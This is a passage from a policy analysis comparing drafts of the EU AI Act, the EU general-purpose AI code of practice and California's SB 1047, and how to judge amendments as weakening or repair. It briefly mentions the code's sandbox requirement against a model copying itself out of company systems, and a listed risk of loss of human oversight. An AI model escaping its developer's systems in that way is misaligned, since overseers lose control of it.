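Spain, then chairing the Council, went back to binding duties. The compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, required every provider to evaluate and document its model. Providers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or available to at least 10,000 business users in the EU formed an upper tier, and they also had to assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. The text left the maximum fine blank, as "[X]%" of turnover. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish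 Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the approach.

### The final rules

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Its rules for foundation models became Articles 51 to 55 of the act, with the fines in Article 101. Providers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). As enacted, the act delayed the fines for another year.

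The European Commission's *Article 51* creates the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and gives two ways into it. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII, the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the computation. Article 52 requires a provider whose model exceeds the threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks, but allows it to argue that the model is an exception.

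The ten thousand chips that would need almost four months to reach California's threshold would reach the AI Act's final threshold in about twelve days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing models in the upper tier. The final threshold is a tenth of the one in the Spanish text. By most outside estimates, GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the final threshold but well below the Spanish one. Negotiators made the law stricter by lowering the number, though someone reading a list of changes could easily mistake this for a weakening.

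The final act weakened the Spanish text's other trigger, which automatically put a model in the upper tier if it had 10,000 business users. That number is now only one of the factors the Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model.

Article 53 requires providers of models below the systemic-risk tier to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. For models in the systemic-risk tier, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity. *GPAI models* quotes the first three of these added duties in shortened form. A code of practice under Article 56 explains in more detail what the duties require.

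The table compares the versions. It leaves out the 2021 proposal, whose column would be empty.

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, 18 November 2023 | Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Systems with possible high-risk uses, unless the provider excludes those uses | All foundation models | All foundation models | All models, with an upper tier from 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | All models, with an upper tier from 10^25 operations or by designation |
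| Risk assessment | Yes, once the Commission adapts the rules | All models | No legal duty | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| Testing | Yes, once the Commission adapts the rules | All models | No legal duty, but the model card may report results | All models | Upper tier, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Incident reports | None, only monitoring after release | None in Article 28b | None | Upper tier | Upper tier |
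| Security | Yes, once the Commission adapts the rules | All models | Model card must address it | Upper tier, including physical infrastructure | Upper tier, including physical infrastructure |
| Open-source models | Covered | Covered | No exemption mentioned | Governments asked whether to exempt them below the tier | Exempt below the tier from documentation, but not from the copyright duties |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €10 million or 2% | None at first | "[X]%" | €15 million or 3% |

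No version is the strictest in every row. Parliament covers the most models, but its maximum fine for foundation models is the lowest of the three that give a figure, and its article on them has no duty to report incidents. (How far fines based on turnover deter companies is a question for the case of New York.)

### The direction of change

The next table codes what happened to each of the four safety duties (risk assessment, testing, incident reporting and security) between the baseline and the final act. It separates models below the final threshold from those above it because the outcomes differ so much.

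| Baseline | Models below the tier | Models above the tier | Gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | No change, no duties in either text | 4 added | +4 |
| Council, December 2022 | 3 removed | 1 added, 3 retained | −2 |
| Parliament, June 2023 | 3 removed | 1 added, 1 strengthened, 1 retained, 1 weakened | −2 |
| Three governments, November 2023 | No change, no legal duties in either text | 4 added | +4 |
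| Spanish presidency, November 2023 | 1 removed | 1 strengthened, 3 retained | 0 |

The final act is clearly stronger than the 2021 proposal and the three governments' paper. It is weaker than Parliament's text for models below the tier, whose providers no longer have to assess risks, test the model or secure it. For models above the tier, it is arguably slightly stronger than Parliament's text. The act added incident reporting and extended the security requirement to physical infrastructure, but it narrowed the risk assessment from Parliament's long list of harms to "systemic risks at Union level".

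Several of these codes are open to dispute. The Council's duties depended on an act that the Commission never wrote, so coding three of them as "retained" assumes that the Commission would have kept them largely intact. The Council row also covers only systems whose providers had not excluded high-risk uses. The comparison with the Spanish text does not show that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations moved into the upper tier and gained three duties, unless they already had enough business users to qualify.

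The four duties are only part of the law. The final act also dropped Parliament's requirements for quality management, registration and energy-saving design. But it requires providers below the tier to have a copyright policy and exposes them to fines, both of which the three governments would have spared them. For small open-source models, the final act may be weaker than even the governments' paper. The paper proposed a model card for every foundation model and mentions no exception for open source, while the act exempts small open-source models from technical documentation.

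Adding the two groups of models together is also arbitrary. Suppose that models above the tier would have provided a share *p* of the total risk reduction under Parliament's text, and that the final act keeps all of the protection for them and a tenth of it for the rest. The retained value is then:

V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1

Much of the argument over whether the EU gutted its foundation-model rules is about *p*, the share of the protection that came from the largest models. If *p* was 90%, the final act keeps 91% of the protection; if it was 50%, the act keeps 55%. People who worry mainly about catastrophic misuse of the most capable models can reasonably think that Parliament lost little, while someone who worries about bias and illegal content in ordinary chatbots can conclude from the same articles that it lost a great deal.

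### Choosing a baseline

The EU case includes all five of the baselines that a researcher is likely to consider for any bill. Each answers a different question.

Comparing the final law with the introduced text shows how the legislature changed the proposal. This is the easiest comparison, since the introduced text is public and has a fixed date. It is misleading when the first draft overlooks a problem. The Commission's draft had no rules on foundation models, so every such rule in the final law counts as a gain, however much negotiators weakened it along the way. The comparison also misses any weakening caused by lobbying before the proposal was published.

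Using the 2021 proposal as the baseline also creates a mathematical problem. The proposal would have reduced the risks of foundation models only indirectly, through its rules on applications, so calculating the retained value means dividing by a number close to zero, which gives an enormous or meaningless result. When the baseline is this weak, a researcher should report the difference in risk reduction between the two texts instead.

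The same applies to a baseline of no law, which is used to judge whether the public is better off for having the act at all. Without the AI Act, the EU's privacy law and companies' own published commitments would still have applied, and some member states might have passed their own AI laws. The usual mistake with this baseline is to overlook these protections. One purpose of the act, according to its first recital, is to prevent member states from restricting AI systems unless the act allows it. A weak EU law can therefore leave people in some countries worse off than no EU law would, if it displaces a stronger national one.

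Comparing the final law with its strongest draft, as campaigners prefer, is biased towards finding a loss. If five drafts and a final text differed in strength only by chance, the final text would be equally likely to hold any rank among the six. It would therefore be weaker than the strongest draft five times out of six, even though nobody had weakened anything on purpose. The bias grows if the researcher picks the strictest wording for each provision separately. For the EU, that would combine Parliament's scope, the Council's fines and Spain's incident reports into a law that nobody proposed.

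Parliament's text is less open to this objection than most, because a whole chamber adopted it by a large majority. But it was also an opening bid, which Parliament had reason to pad. Suppose that both sides expect to split the difference. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 100, the Council stands at 20 and Parliament wants 60. If the final text *F* is the midpoint between Parliament's bid *b* and the Council's position *c*, then:

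F = (b + c) / 2, so b = 2F − c = 2 × 60 − 20 = 100

Parliament should bid 100 to get the 60 it wants, but a researcher who uses that bid as the baseline will then record a loss of 40 points. Opponents can also start lower than they need to. The three governments' paper may have been such a bid, and if so, the +4 in the table overstates the achievement of beating it.

Padding, meaning demands made partly to be traded away, is hard to prove, but the Spanish presidency's note contains a good example. Parliament and the Council disagreed in six places about whether the Commission should make later changes by implementing acts, over which national governments have more control, or by delegated acts, which Parliament can block. The presidency told the other governments that it intended to insist on implementing acts, but in the same paragraph it asked which of the six they really needed, so that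 it would know what it could concede. One of the six was the power to change the compute threshold, and the final Article 51 provides for delegated acts.

Parliament's internal notes would presumably show the same thing. Without them, a researcher can look at how negotiators handled a provision during the talks. A demand was probably padding if it was introduced late, had little detail and was dropped early. Article 28b was detailed from the start, and members from different parties publicly refused to give up binding rules. The core of the article was probably a sincere demand, although that doesn't show that Parliament ever expected to win all of it for every small model.

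The natural baseline for judging what a lobbying campaign achieved is the last text before the campaign began. For the three governments, that would be the Commission's original two-tier proposal. Their influence looks large if that proposal is compared with the following day's non-binding version, but small if it is compared with the final act, which imposes binding duties. Both impressions are partly right, since a campaign can change the direction of negotiations for a week without deciding the outcome.

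This baseline may miss the effect of earlier lobbying, which rarely has a clear starting date. More than 150 executives had signed an open letter against Parliament's text in June 2023, and the three governments had distanced themselves from the presidency's approach in the weeks before their paper. If their pressure had already softened the tiered proposal, measuring from 18 November understates its effect. Texts from the middle of a negotiation are also hard to find. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets out the Commission, Parliament and Council positions side by side, together with compromise wording generated by software. Its columns provide the three official baselines but include neither the governments' paper nor the Spanish text.

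When deciding whether to accept a compromise, the most important baseline is the text that would otherwise have passed. Researchers can only estimate that text. In December 2023 the negotiators were short of time. TIME reported that they hoped to finish before February 2024, because that year's parliamentary elections could otherwise delay the act until early 2025. If Parliament had refused the deal, it might have won its own text later, settled for a code of conduct, or ended up with nothing.

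The result depends heavily on the odds of each outcome. To illustrate with invented values, suppose Parliament's text is worth 100, the final act 60, a law with only a code of conduct 20, and no law 0.

| If Parliament had refused the deal | Parliament's text | Code only | No law | Expected value | Final act compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic odds | 30% | 40% | 30% | 38 | Gain of 22 |
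| Optimistic odds | 60% | 30% | 10% | 66 | Loss of 6 |

The compromise gave up 40 points of Parliament's text. It was still a good deal if the pessimistic odds were right, but Parliament should have held out if the optimistic ones were. The negotiators knew more about the real odds than any outsider, but they also had a strong incentive to describe the deal they had signed as the best one available.

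## The EU code of practice: duties left for later documents to fill in

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't list those risks or specify how much mitigation is enough. A code of practice, finished about a year after the act became law, supplies most of these details.

The wording of Article 55 stayed the same while experts drafted the code, but successive drafts differed on whether outsiders must test a model before release and how well a company must protect it from theft. Comparing versions of the statute misses these changes to the duty. A program that measured text distance would report zero, and a coder using Zhu's categories would mark every duty as retained.

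### What Article 56 hands over

Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises foundation models, responsible for getting codes of practice written. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the AI Act is a product-safety law, and that such laws rely heavily on harmonised standards, the technical rules that European standards bodies write. The code is meant to serve until such standards exist for foundation models, so the standards bodies may eventually take over writing the details.

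Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the act's deadline. The act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

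Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance once the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Both did so in August 2025. For companies that adhere to the code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. This does not give them full legal protection, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

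A company that doesn't sign the code has the same duties under Article 55 and faces the same fines, but it has to show by other means that it meets those duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, warns that such a company may face closer scrutiny. The obvious way for a regulator to judge the company's other means of compliance is to compare them with the code, so a weaker code would probably lower the standard for companies that don't sign, too.

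### From the drafts to the final code

The table compares five provisions of the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier.

| Provision | Earlier text | Final code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Five (second draft) | Four, without illegal discrimination | Weakened, although two of the other risks became broader |
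| External evaluation before release | For all models (first draft), then only for new risks or where the company lacks expertise (second draft) | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or the company can't find evaluators | Weakened, but with more detail on how to do it |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" (the act) | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Clarified |
| Security level | The third of five levels defined by RAND (second draft) | The company sets a goal, above a fixed floor | Similar floor, with some protections removed and others added |
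| Publication | Public versions with redactions (second draft) | Summaries, and only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Weakened |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, listed five systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drops discrimination from the list. Signatories must still consider it when they look for further risks, but they may conclude that it isn't systemic. They must define measurable risk tiers for every listed risk, but may use other criteria for an unlisted risk if tiers don't suit it.

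I think "weakened" fits this change better than "repair", because a required assessment became optional, though the choice is close. The legal argument for "repair" is that the act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much older model can discriminate against job applicants. But the act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the second draft suggested that the risk grows with these models because companies build many products on one model, which can spread its biases to all of them.

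Two of the remaining risks became broader. The entry on weapons now covers accidents as well as attacks, and the entry on manipulation covers attempts to influence a few powerful decision-makers as well as large populations.

The commitment to external evaluation changed the most. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the first draft's commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and adds that the AI Act does not provide for such external audits. The second draft limited this testing to cases where a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself.

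In the final code, a lack of in-house expertise no longer triggers external evaluation if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. This exemption is fairly narrow, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must know the old model in some depth. A company can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code does specify what evaluators need, including access to versions of the model with few safeguards, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

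The code replaces a vague phrase with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. This would reward a company for not looking, so signatories must also search sources such as police and media reports. The second draft also required companies to set out in advance which corrective measures they might take after an incident, but the final code omits this commitment.

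Comparing the drafts without reading the final code's glossary can make the change to the security provision look like a larger concession than it is. Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action* (2024) reports that the first draft left the security level open and invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply. The second draft chose the third of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. That level is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders. The final code has each company define its own "Security Goal", but under the glossary that goal must cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This closely follows RAND's own description of the threat at its third level.

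Other security changes did weaken the code. The second draft protected unreleased algorithmic insights as well as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), while the detailed measures in the final code protect only the weights. The final code also replaced frequent security reviews by an accredited third party with regular external reviews, required only where internal expertise is inadequate. It sensibly exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The final code is stricter in requiring signatories to use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

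The second draft let companies redact commercial information from public reports if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. The final code lets them remove sensitive commercial information without meeting that test, and requires them to publish at most a summary. The AI Office still receives the reports almost entirely unredacted. The public therefore lost more access than the regulator did, which matters if outside researchers are better at finding mistakes than an office with few staff.

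At least one important provision outside the table became stronger. The second draft asked companies to describe what would make them stop developing or releasing a model. Under the final code, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also presents this decision as a required step before deployment. The weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them.

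The drafters also dropped the key performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said they were not expected in the final version either. A count of provisions would record dozens of losses, but many of the indicators only restated a duty as a percentage. One, for example, was the share of commitments for which a company had documented its procedures, with a target of 100%, and losing it weakens the code very little. The move from six-monthly to yearly reviews of a company's safety framework probably matters more, although in most cases signatories must still update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

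### Scoring a vague duty

For a phrase such as "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", it is better to score both the weakest and the strongest reading that a competent lawyer could defend, because a coder who has to give one score is mostly guessing. The coder can then narrow the range when a later document rules out some readings.

RAND's levels can illustrate this for the security duty in Article 55. Suppose, using invented percentages, that security at the second level, ordinary professional practice, would prevent 30% of the expected harm from stolen models. The third level would prevent 60%, and the fourth, which is meant to withstand most operations by states, would prevent 80%. A company could argue that "adequate" means the second level, and a strict regulator could argue for the fourth, so the act alone scores 30 to 80.

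The second draft specified the third level, so it scores 60. The final code scores between 50 and 80, depending on how strictly it is read. On a lax reading, a company nominally meets the minimum but substitutes its own measures and phases them in slowly, which might score 50. On a strict reading, the goal has to cover all "expected threat actors", which for a very capable model include states, so the score is 80.

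The share of the original ambiguity that the code removed is:

1 − (80 − 50) / (80 − 30) = 40%

The code raised the bottom of the range by 20 points and left the top unchanged. It made the duty clearer than the act alone did, and the clarification favoured the public. Compared with the second draft, the retained value is between 50/60 and 80/60, or 83% to 133%. A coder should not call that a weakening or a strengthening, because the direction is known only when the whole new range lies on one side of the old score.

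A weakness of this method is that researchers must judge which readings are plausible. They can reduce the problem by asking several lawyers who haven't read the later document to set the range, since anyone who already knows the answer will find it hard to imagine the alternatives. They should also keep separate ranges for signatories and other companies, because signatories have agreed to the code's narrower reading of the duty, while a company that refused to sign can still argue for the weakest reading of the act.

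If a code demands more than the strongest plausible reading of the statute, which is the top of the range, companies can object that it is new law made without a vote. The external evaluation requirement is the most open to this objection, because Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't mention outside evaluators.

### For and against delegation

In October 2023, before the act was finished, Google proposed in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that the act state only the objective of addressing new risks from new capabilities. Voluntary codes would settle how to assess the risks, which models to cover and what mitigation was appropriate. Google called universal testing by outsiders disproportionate, citing trade secrets and a shortage of qualified testers.

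Google got part of what it wanted. The details of assessment and mitigation were left to a code, and the exception for companies that can't find evaluators addresses its concern about the shortage of evaluators. But legislators kept binding duties in the act and used a compute threshold to decide which models were covered, although Google had argued that compute was a poor measure of risk. This doesn't prove that the paper influenced the result, since other companies and several governments wanted similar things.

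The best argument for delegation is that methods of testing AI models go out of date quickly. Google claimed that if legislators had written specific tools for measuring capabilities into law, those tools would already have been obsolete when it wrote. The act's threshold of 10^25 operations supports the argument because it may also become outdated. In a statement published with the final chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs say they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but warn that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, and they recommend regular reviews of the code, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

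But this argument covers only some of what the act left open. The best way to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon will change with the technology, while the question of whether the company alone may run the test will remain, because it concerns trust and conflicts of interest. Legislators could have required external evaluation in Article 55 and left the methods to the code.

Leaving such questions open also gives industry a second chance to win arguments. The first draft's commitment to external evaluation, for example, shrank in later drafts. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that industry bodies were still calling the external assessments "burdensome" after the third draft. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs and can afford to comment on every draft, which few charities can.

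Not every change made after complaints weakened the code, though. The first draft required a company's report on a model to match what the company had used internally to decide on release. Respondents objected that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters replaced the requirement with a duty to explain the reasoning behind the decision. If the objection was right, the original wording would have discouraged research that the code was meant to promote. The drafters also kept external assessment as the default, although lobbyists had asked them to make it optional.

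Delegation can also add protection that the statute lacked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. The chairs, who are judging their own work, call it the best framework of its kind in the world, but they also admit to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The final code is much more specific than Article 55 on nearly every point in the table. It is less certain that those details will last, because officials can loosen the code as well as tighten it without a new law.

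### Signatures and enforcement

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had wanted to protect from binding rules, also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

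Article 55 still applies to Meta despite its refusal to sign the code, but the refusal leaves more room to argue about what the article requires. As with exemptions, the non-signatories' share of the risk is more important than their number, because one careless developer of a very capable model could matter more than all the signatories together.

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. By early October 2026 the Commission had held those powers for only two months, which is very little time for a disputed case to settle what "adequate" or "acceptable" means.

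How far the AI Office can narrow these terms depends partly on its staff. A regulator without people who can check a company's evaluations will usually have to accept the company's own reading of the duty. The chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They also urged the Commission to recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays well above usual government rates and approaches leading researchers directly.

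## California's SB 1047: telling weakening from repair

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to keep the most powerful AI models from causing mass deaths or comparable damage. Legislators amended it ten times before passing it that August, and almost every amendment had at least one defender who called it a correction. A coder using Zhu's categories would mark most of the best-known changes as weakened or removed, but much of the dispute was about whether the old wording would have protected anyone.

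### The bill as introduced

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model likely to perform about as well. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This determination required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties.

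A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and follow official guidance. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and preventing harm. It could not start training or later release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance and review companies' certifications. The attorney general would sue violators for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for repeat violations.

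### Before the August amendments

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the first text and the final one. Some of the most important changes came well before the widely reported August amendments. By June, the bill no longer covered a model just because it performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and the computing power used for training also had to cost more than $100 million. Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power, so these changes may have narrowed the bill more than any of the August amendments.

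The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then strengthened the bill. As written, a developer could have copied its model onto other hardware and claimed that the copy was an exempt "derivative". The committee closed that loophole. It also replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which arguably required only an effort, with a flat ban. And it made outside audits mandatory from 2028, with no release allowed until an auditor had certified compliance. (The final text brought the audits forward to 2026 but dropped the certificate.)

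The committee also removed the safety determination, by then renamed the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "catch-22", because a developer had to judge a model before training it but could judge it only by training it. This overstated the problem, since a developer could skip the exemption and accept the full duties. Still, it made little sense to ask a company to certify a model that didn't exist. Removing the exemption fixed this defect and made the bill stricter, because every covered developer then had to follow the full rules.

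### A test for repair

Four questions help to separate repair from weakening:

1. Does the change lower protection in any realistic scenario?
2. Does it cure a legal or technical defect?
3. Was a narrower cure available?
4. Who asked for it, and did supporters of the bill's aim accept it?

For the first question, the coder should write down a specific scenario, including who does what and how each version of the bill would apply. Otherwise the coder can always imagine some remote case in which the old text was better. The coder should compare the new text with how the old provision would have worked in practice.

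A change that lowers protection without fixing a defect is a weakening. If a change lowers protection and also fixes a defect, its classification depends on the third question, whether a narrower amendment would have fixed the defect. If so, any protection lost beyond what that amendment required is a weakening. If not, the change is a repair, because the old protection would not have worked in practice.

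The answer to the fourth question is evidence, but it isn't enough to decide how to code an amendment. A company can ask for a good amendment out of self-interest, and supporters may accept a bad one to save the bill.

Two of the August amendments do not lower protection in a realistic scenario. One removed a rule requiring developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices. That rule had little to do with catastrophes, although a count of provisions would include its removal as a loss. The other moved the deadline for developers to record their specific tests from before training to before release. Anthropic (2024) had pointed out in July that training can take months and that nobody can describe every later test in advance.

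### The five main changes

The final wording comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The earlier wording is from February, except for the fine-tuning rule, which is from June.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The Frontier Model Division writes guidance, reviews certifications and advises the attorney general. | No Division. The Government Operations Agency takes over some of its work, with a nine-member board. |
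| False statements | "a certification under penalty of perjury" | A "statement of compliance" signed by a senior officer |
| Standard for the protocol | It "provides reasonable assurance" that the developer will prevent critical harm. | It must satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care". |
| Attorney general | Fines for any violation, but injunctions only after harm or when there is an imminent risk | Fines for developers mainly after harm or when there is an imminent risk, but injunctions without that condition |
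| Fine-tuned models | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations creates a new covered model. | The fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. |

The Frontier Model Division was meant to give California its own experts on frontier models. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, three of its jobs moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the change was a response to worries about "excessive institutional overhead", which is a complaint about cost rather than a defect in the law.

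Without the Division, a company could realistically file a protocol with a serious technical gap that the attorney general's lawyers miss but the Division's specialists might have caught. However, the new agency could issue binding rules for auditors, while the Division could only have issued guidance.

How much California lost depends on which draft is the baseline. In February, the Division could set binding standards because developers had to "implement" its guidance. By July, they only had to "consider" it, so measured from that draft, California lost only an advisory office.

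The February text made it perjury for an executive to knowingly lie in a model's safety certification, even if nobody was hurt. Calvin says that under the final text, existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply, so losing the perjury provision probably weakened the bill only slightly.

The case for removing the perjury clause rested largely on a misunderstanding. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes critics who claimed that any mistake in a safety filing could send a developer to jail. But perjury requires a knowing lie, so an honest mistake wouldn't qualify. Legislators could have kept the clause and added a sentence to make this clear.

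The change looks less harmless alongside the new limit on fines. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), false statements would now lead only to civil penalties. But the final text generally fines developers only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk, so a false statement that caused neither would seem to carry no fine under the bill itself.

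Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" shifted the bill's standard from the result to the developer's conduct. A developer no longer needed good grounds for believing that its protocol would work, but had to be as careful as a reasonable person would have been. Brookings concludes that the change probably meant less rigor in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied "reasonable care" for hundreds of years.

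The two standards differ most when a whole industry is careless. Suppose no developer tests whether its model can help design a pathogen, because the test is slow and expensive. A company that skips the test can't offer much assurance, but it can argue that it took as much care as everyone else. Under the final text, a developer's protocol is compared with those of its competitors. The comparison is "not conclusive", so a court could still find the whole industry negligent.

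The "reasonable assurance" standard was legally uncertain, and few developers could have known how much assurance was enough. But legislators could have defined the term instead of replacing it with "reasonable care". They kept the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which never relied on either phrase.

The final text of SB 1047 does not require the attorney general to wait for a catastrophe before seeking an injunction, a court order to do or stop something. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* claims that the bill now does. Anthropic (2024), however, complained to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm had occurred.

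The limit moved from injunctions to fines. The gain on injunctions is smaller than it looks because, as Calvin explains, California courts already grant them only for acts that threaten irreparable injury. The loss on fines is more serious. If a company spent $100 million on computing power, skipped its safety tests and happened to cause no harm, the earlier text would have allowed a fine of at least $10 million for a first violation. The final text allows a fine only if skipping the tests created an imminent risk. Otherwise, the attorney general can at most ask a judge to order the company to comply.

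Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state might punish companies for departing from useless rules. Anthropic had needed months to write its own safety framework, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. This uncertainty is a good reason not to fine a company for choosing an unusual test, but it hardly justifies excusing a company that has no protocol at all. Anthropic itself had proposed that the state should still be able to enforce the law before any harm occurred against companies that failed to publish or implement a protocol, or lied about it. The legislature conceded more on fines than Anthropic had asked for.

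Smaller edits also weakened the bill. The February text required the attorney general to sue when there was reasonable cause ("shall"), while the final text only allowed it ("may"). The maximum fine became a percentage of the cost of computing power alone, leaving out other development costs such as data.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. The June committee had doubts about the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations because far less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. It cited OpenAI's claim that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), were enough. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

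The $10 million condition at first exempts almost nobody. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who reaches the compute threshold has already passed the cost threshold. The condition matters once computing prices have fallen by two thirds, or if the agency sets a much lower compute threshold. It then benefits open-source developers by assuring them that a small project will never bring them under the law.

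It is doubtful that the final text keeps the original developer responsible for cheaply altered copies, as supporters assumed it would. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative", which the developer must consider, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards is neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative, a gap that the June definition did not have.

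This looks like a drafting slip, and a court might interpret the text to avoid it, since the protocol must still address the risks of later modifications. A narrower fix would have put the cost condition only in the rule for when a fine-tuner becomes a developer.

### Where fair coders would disagree

| Change | Lowers protection? | Cures a defect? | Likeliest code | Fair alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
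| Division dropped | Yes, less expert review | No | Weakened | Moved |
| Perjury removed | Slightly, if at all | It removes a common misreading | Repair | Weakened |
| Reasonable care | Yes, if the whole industry is careless | Yes, an unclear standard | Weakened | Repair |
| Fines limited | Yes, for violations that happen to do no harm | Partly | Weakened | Mixed, because injunctions became easier |
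| $10 million threshold | Only on a literal reading of "derivative" | Yes, uncertainty for small developers | Repair | Weakened |

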